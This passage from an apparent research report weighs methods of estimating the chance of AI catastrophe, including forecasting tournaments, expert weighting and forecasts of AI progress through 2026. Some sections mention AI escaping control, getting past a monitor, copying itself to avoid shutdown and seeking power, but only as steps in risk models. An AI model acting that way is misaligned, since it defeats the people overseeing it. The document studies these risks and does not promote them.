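Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a reference class, a set of similar cases to count. Insurers have one for car accidents, and their estimates might vary by a fifth depending on which drivers they include. Forecasters of political events have a harder choice. In 2015, a forecaster judging whether Greece would leave the euro could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction from AI, proposed reference classes include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents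 that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A theory can sometimes replace a reference class. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would ruin agriculture. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but that assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

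Narayanan and Kapoor deny that forecasting skill carries over to a catastrophe with no precedent. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we would not start preparing for them. They also argue that scoring can't catch forecasters who exaggerate small risks. In their example, one forecaster gives the true probability of every event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

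Those totals depend heavily on the set-up. Only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%, and luck on the other 99 hides the difference between the two forecasters. If both answered the same questions, as the experts in Cooke's method do, most of that luck would cancel, and the logarithmic score would need roughly 100,000 questions. If every question concerned an event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, 300 questions would usually be enough, because normally none of the events would happen and the forecaster who kept saying 1% would look too high. Forecasting questions could therefore in principle reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks, but someone would have to write hundreds of them about rare events, and the answers still wouldn't show how well the same people forecast extinction.

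A biased community can stay biased when it has no outcomes to check its forecasts against. People who overrate AI risk may never discover their error, because they have no equivalent of the repeated elections that would soon expose forecasters who always favoured incumbents. The model-error rule doesn't solve this problem, since no model can supply the probability that it is itself wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument would matter even if the estimates were fairly accurate. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the open release of AI models would place a heavy burden on some companies and users, and would owe them a better explanation than the median estimate from a survey. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts as research or as a guide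 for private decisions.

### Replies to the sceptics

The simplest reply is that decisions can't wait for the evidence the sceptics want. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a risk model without comparing it with outcomes, but the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes. They think a model should be judged by whether it equips people to make reasonable decisions under uncertainty. This is a good reason to make some estimate, but it doesn't make any particular estimate accurate.

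Refusing to estimate a risk can also hide a judgment about its size. Suppose a safeguard would cost $2 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $100 billion if the disaster came. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 2%, even if nobody has stated that number. A sceptic can defensibly argue that whoever wants to impose the cost must justify it first. But that rule settles the decision without showing that the risk is low, and a government that follows it should say so.

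Unreliable risk estimates are also a problem for those who oppose restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. They recommend policies that would help on balance even if the risk is negligible, and the reader suggested checking that these policies would also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor consider why forecasters might overestimate the risk but set aside reasons they might underestimate it because, they say, high estimates are the ones being used to justify restrictions. That may be fair in a debate about the burden of proof, but it is a poor way to estimate the risk, and the reader's objection seems right.

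Another reader pointed out that any such probability depends on what people do in response. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it, but it would be a mistake to count on their success and conclude that no effort is needed. The usual solution is to estimate the risk without any countermeasures. This baseline is hard to define for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Two experts may disagree about the risk only because they assume different amounts of safety work.

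### Validation without outcomes

An analyst can still test parts of a model, and Jackson and colleagues suggest starting with its internal behaviour. If the total barely changes when one input varies widely, an error in that input matters less. If the same inputs matter most whichever expert's answers the analyst uses, the structure is at least coherent. A coherent model can still be wrong about the world, so these checks mainly show where to look for better evidence.

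Analysts can learn more from experiments on single steps. In an uplift study, researchers give some novices access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a task such as a hacking challenge. Suppose the experts behind a risk model had estimated that novices with AI would complete one step 50% of the time, and a trial finds 30%. The experts' estimate for that step was too high, and correcting it lowers the model's total by 40%. It is important to compare the two figures before updating the model, because the trial's result then replaces the estimate being tested.

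Historical data are harder to use. Incident reports have gaps, and sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, attacks carried out without AI will also become harder to find, so the baseline for measuring its effect will gradually disappear.

### Seeds for single inputs

Despite their scepticism, Rae and Alexander trust experts on well-understood mechanisms, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that success in predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting more of them. An analyst could therefore use seeds more modestly, to weight experts on single inputs to a risk model. SaferAI's procedure would be a natural place to try this, because Murray and colleagues already prepare their experts with simple calibration exercises.

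The six seeds below are invented examples. For each, experts would give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles before the result appeared.

| Seed question | Input it would inform | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What percentage of tasks will a named company's next system complete on a new cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks)? | Whether AI has the dangerous ability | Having an ability doesn't mean anyone will use it |
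| In a trial now under way, what percentage of novices with AI will complete a given step of an attack? | Chance of passing that step | Volunteers may differ from criminals |
| How many ransomware attacks on small businesses will a named tracker record next quarter? | Number of attackers and attempts | Many victims don't report attacks |
| What will the median loss from those attacks be? | Damage per successful attack | Reveals little about extreme losses |
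| What percentage of companies in a forthcoming survey will let AI agents make payments without approval? | How widely people deploy risky systems | Answers may not match practice |
| In what percentage of runs of a planned test will an AI agent get past its monitor? | Chance that a system escapes control | A system may behave differently if it recognises a test |

One question of each kind would not be enough to set weights. Cooke calculated how often an overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, would outscore a perfectly calibrated one by luck. This happens 24% of the time with five seed questions and 14% with ten. Ten seed questions for each of the six inputs would add 60 questions to the 50 that each expert in SaferAI's ransomware study had to answer twice.

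Splitting the seeds among inputs also makes each set of weights less reliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* compares Cooke's weights with a steadier scheme, called global weighting, on a panel of language models. Cooke's weights were 0.7 percentage points less accurate with five seeds per subject and 0.6 points more accurate with 50.

Many of the answers to AI seeds would also depend on the same thing, how fast AI is improving. Calleo shows that if the true answers' positions within an expert's ranges have a correlation of at least *ρ* for every pair of seeds, the effective number of independent seeds stays below 3.7/*ρ*, however many the analyst adds. A minimum correlation of 0.25 caps that number at about 15, and one of 0.5 caps it at about seven. Mixing benchmark scores with loss figures and survey results should help more than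 adding another ten benchmarks.

An analyst might have enough seed questions to weight two experts on the first two steps of the three-step model that opens this report, but none for the last step.

| Step | Expert A | Expert B | Weights (A, B) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has the ability | 60% | 80% | 80%, 20% | 64% |
| A system escapes, given the ability | 20% | 40% | 30%, 70% | 34% |
| People fail to stop it, given an escape | 10% | 50% | Equal | 30% |

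The pooled figures multiply to 6.5%. Equal weights on every step would have given 6.3%, so using the seeds hardly changed the total. The experts disagree most about the last step, where the seeds are no use, just as the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed mainly about what happens after deployment.

Expert A did better on questions about ability and expert B on questions about escape, so the earlier weights favor different experts. Neither result shows who better understands how governments and companies would respond to an emergency. Leaving the last step unweighted at least avoids claiming evidence that nobody has. The analyst should also describe the same escape to both experts before asking about it, so that both answer for the same kind of system.

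Dividing the problem up like this has a drawback. Rae and Alexander warn that a domain expert's main advantage may be knowing how the parts of a problem fit together, which is lost if the analyst has already fixed the steps. Asking each expert what the three steps leave out would recover some of that advantage.

Weighting the two experts equally on the last step is still a choice, and neither expert believes the resulting 30%. A census of opinion, the fallback that Cooke and Goossens recommend, would report their answers separately. The total is 2.2% with A's 10% for the last step and 10.9% with B's 50%.

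## What do AI forecasts that can already be checked show about whose judgment to weight?

Many people who have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe have also forecast how fast AI would improve, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The richest source is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the XPT, whose 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats.

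### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others. Nobody can pay out on a forecast for 2100, so for the long-run questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other participants will forecast. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians:

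| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, compared with 88 superforecasters.

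The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to come from different views of how fragile the world is in general, and knowing more about AI would not resolve that part.

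Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed on questions where they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Dropout and the format may also help explain why the gap persisted. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and one participant doubted that written comment threads were suited to such a complicated subject.

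Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's forecasts, could be used to weight the participants, since they already exist and cover the long-run questions. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts had a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar suggests this may be because they are a small community who discuss forecasts a lot. The score also seems likely to penalise anyone who holds an unusual view and assumes that others share it, whether or not the view is right.

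### Scoring the first 38 questions

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* puts the difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants at 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance.

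Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
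| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made them more accurate only about AI. Their greater accuracy there may come partly from knowledge of AI and partly from a tendency to expect a lot from their own field, and results on four benchmarks can't separate the two.

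Most individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend formula either. These results support pooling the participants' forecasts more than they support choosing among the participants.

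### What a missing correlation does to the weights

The Institute also checked whether accuracy on the 38 questions went with high or low estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. This has a direct consequence for performance weighting, because for any set of weights

weighted average = plain average + (covariance of weights and estimates) / (average weight)

If the weights are unrelated to the estimates, the second term is zero and the weighting changes nothing. Suppose two forecasters have good records and two have poor ones, and in each pair one gives 1% and the other 21%. If each forecaster with a good record gets 40% of the weight and each of the others gets 10%, the result is 11%, the same as a plain average. But Cooke's method often gives all the weight to a single expert. Here that would produce 1% or 21%, depending on which of the two good forecasters scored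 slightly higher on a few dozen questions. So weights based on these scores would not change the answer on average, but luck could move it a long way in a particular case.

For now, the result rules out the claim that the tournament's better forecasters sided with either the worried or the unworried. Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run questions, because 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely, and imprecise measurement weakens any correlation. A correlation also can't show whether the most accurate forecasters agreed with one another about AI risk more than the least accurate did, which would be useful to know.

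An analyst might score only the AI questions, on the grounds that questions about hydrogen are a poor guide to judgment about AI risk. The weights then depend on how many separate pieces of evidence the four AI results provide. The experts gave these results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If each group is treated as one forecaster and the results as independent, the ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. Weighting the two groups' medians in that proportion would give a pooled estimate of 11.8% for catastrophe by 2100, compared with 7.1% under equal weights. But all four results largely reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as a single observation with a typical ratio of 2.8 to 1, the pooled estimate is 9.4%.

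Either way, the calculation assumes that people who made smaller errors in forecasting a mathematics benchmark are also better at judging whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. The Institute's next study gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

### Pairing the concerned with the sceptical

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" between 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all experts, recruited through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and arguing, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

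Both groups were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little even to these small changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

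Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor does disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming. Asked for the chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, the sceptics gave a median of 90% and the concerned 88%. If the catastrophe requires such AI, those figures imply that once it exists the risk this century is very roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. (Medians don't divide exactly, but no rounding will close a gap like that.)

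The groups also looked for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The study's example of a fairly good crux is an event that a concerned participant, whose risk estimate is 25%, thinks has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate drops sharply, to 6.2%. But there is an 80% chance that it doesn't, in which case the participant remains very concerned and the estimate rises to 29.7%.

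The sceptics' best cruxes, meaning the questions whose answers would most change their minds, were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The concerned group's were mostly about progress in alignment research. Commonly discussed topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its capabilities, were weak cruxes, yet these are the topics on which most AI forecasts can be scored.

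The Institute names four questions that divide the sceptics from the concerned: how long AI will take to go far beyond humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Broader habits of thought underlie these disagreements. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from the fate of other large animals when humans arrived. The concerned were also more willing to trust arguments with several logical steps, which the sceptics thought had little value for forecasting. An analyst who gives more weight to one group is therefore partly choosing how far to trust models like Carlsmith's, and should not then count the model as separate evidence for the same conclusion.

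The two sides were closer over a longer period. The concerned gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including a large fall in human wellbeing. But the median year they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics.

### Superforecasters have moved

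The case for discounting superforecasters because of their 2022 record also depends on what they think now. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In one question, panelists rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 with the same people's answers nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the difference between the two groups.

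On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. The panel defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work at a reasonable cost. The superforecasters' median year for it was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. The superforecasters also gave an earlier year, 2028 rather than 2030, for AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. They were slightly more pessimistic about moderate harm too. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62%.

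Even these forecasts may underestimate how fast AI is improving. Both groups expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks of up to about three and a half hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, in May, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes.

### Forecasts of AI progress up to December 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic.

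Todd was on the LEAP panel and includes his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, higher than most people's guess. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

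Todd blames two mistakes for his own misses. He half expected a recent acceleration to fade. He also didn't appreciate that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 10% to 20% on a benchmark is no harder than from 2% to 4%. Both are errors about the shape of a trend, and people could correct them with practice. Todd thinks he had corrected them by the end of 2025.

Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in another survey was close to the result on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, the set of security puzzles that SaferAI used in its risk models, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and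 Todd, who agreed with them, says they were right.

At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75%. Todd puts the figure at 70% to 90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. It overestimated the pace of progress, but its error was smaller than that of most other forecasts, which underestimated the pace.

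The same group has kept revising its forecasts. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November revision was larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their formal model had given that speedup less than a 4% chance.

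All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. The revision is itself a forecast and rests on an estimated speed-up with a wide range, so it isn't yet evidence that anyone's judgment is better. But it shows that a model-derived forecast failed within three months, in a group that had tested its methods more than most. An analyst who relies on such a model for the timing step should allow generously for the model being wrong.

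### From capability to catastrophe

The forecasters with better records on AI also gave higher estimates of its danger. The superforecasters underestimated AI the most and gave low risks, while the AI experts did somewhat better and gave higher ones. Kokotajlo, whose scenario came close to what happened, put the risk of an AI takeover at 65% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. This pattern could be taken as a reason to give more weight to the more worried forecasters on catastrophe risk.

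The first difficulty is that company leaders also did well in Todd's scoring. By the same reasoning, their judgment should get a lot of weight in estimates of the chance of losing control of AI. Hardly anyone would accept that, because they have a commercial interest in the answer and their forecasts were about how good their products would become. Success at forecasting benchmarks is a reason to trust someone's judgment about benchmarks and perhaps about dates. It meets the conditions for carrying over to the early steps of a risk model fairly well, but hardly meets them for the later steps.

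In a follow-up survey that provides a more direct test, tournament participants estimated the chance of human extinction assuming that very advanced AI had arrived by 2070. If disagreement about AI progress were the main source of the gap, this assumption should have removed most of it.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 |
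| If artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| If world output in some year by 2070 is more than 15% above any previous year's | 3% | 1% | 3 |

The gap narrows but remains. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because the figures come from fewer than 25 experts and the follow-up questions defined extinction more loosely. The superforecasters' answers on Carlsmith's premises are stronger evidence for the same conclusion. Raising their 80% estimate for the timelines premise to 100% would increase the product of their six medians only from 0.21% to 0.26%.

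A good counter-argument is that some people gave low risk estimates partly because they underestimated AI. Tournament teams who gave low figures argued that current methods might stop improving and that earlier predictions of advanced AI had failed. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates once they assumed that such AI would exist. Similarly, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave a 2% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, with slow progress as the only alternative, should raise their overall estimate from 3.6% to 6.8%.

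This argument is correct but limited. Anyone who gave a low risk because they expected AI progress to stall should now raise their estimate. But on the panel's figures, that adjustment is at most about fivefold, while the two groups in the paired study gave risk estimates more than 150-fold apart even though both expected powerful AI to be developed.

The argument is stronger if sceptics doubted both rapid AI progress and rapid catastrophe because they assumed the world usually changes slowly. The failure of the first forecast should then weaken the second, but only a little, because the assumption, though wrong about AI's capabilities, has so far held for its effect on the economy. It is also unclear whether slow change in society raises or lowers the risk. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice a dangerous system, but slow institutions would take longer to respond to it.

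An analyst who weights experts separately on each input can use these records to set the weights for dates and capabilities, but should check them often, because superforecasters' views changed between 2022 and 2026. The records don't justify giving anyone's overall estimate more weight. Neither group has a record yet on whether AI systems will seek power, whether people could stop one that did, or what governments would do.

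A few questions about society's response will have answers fairly soon. The median expert and the median superforecaster on LEAP both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released them.
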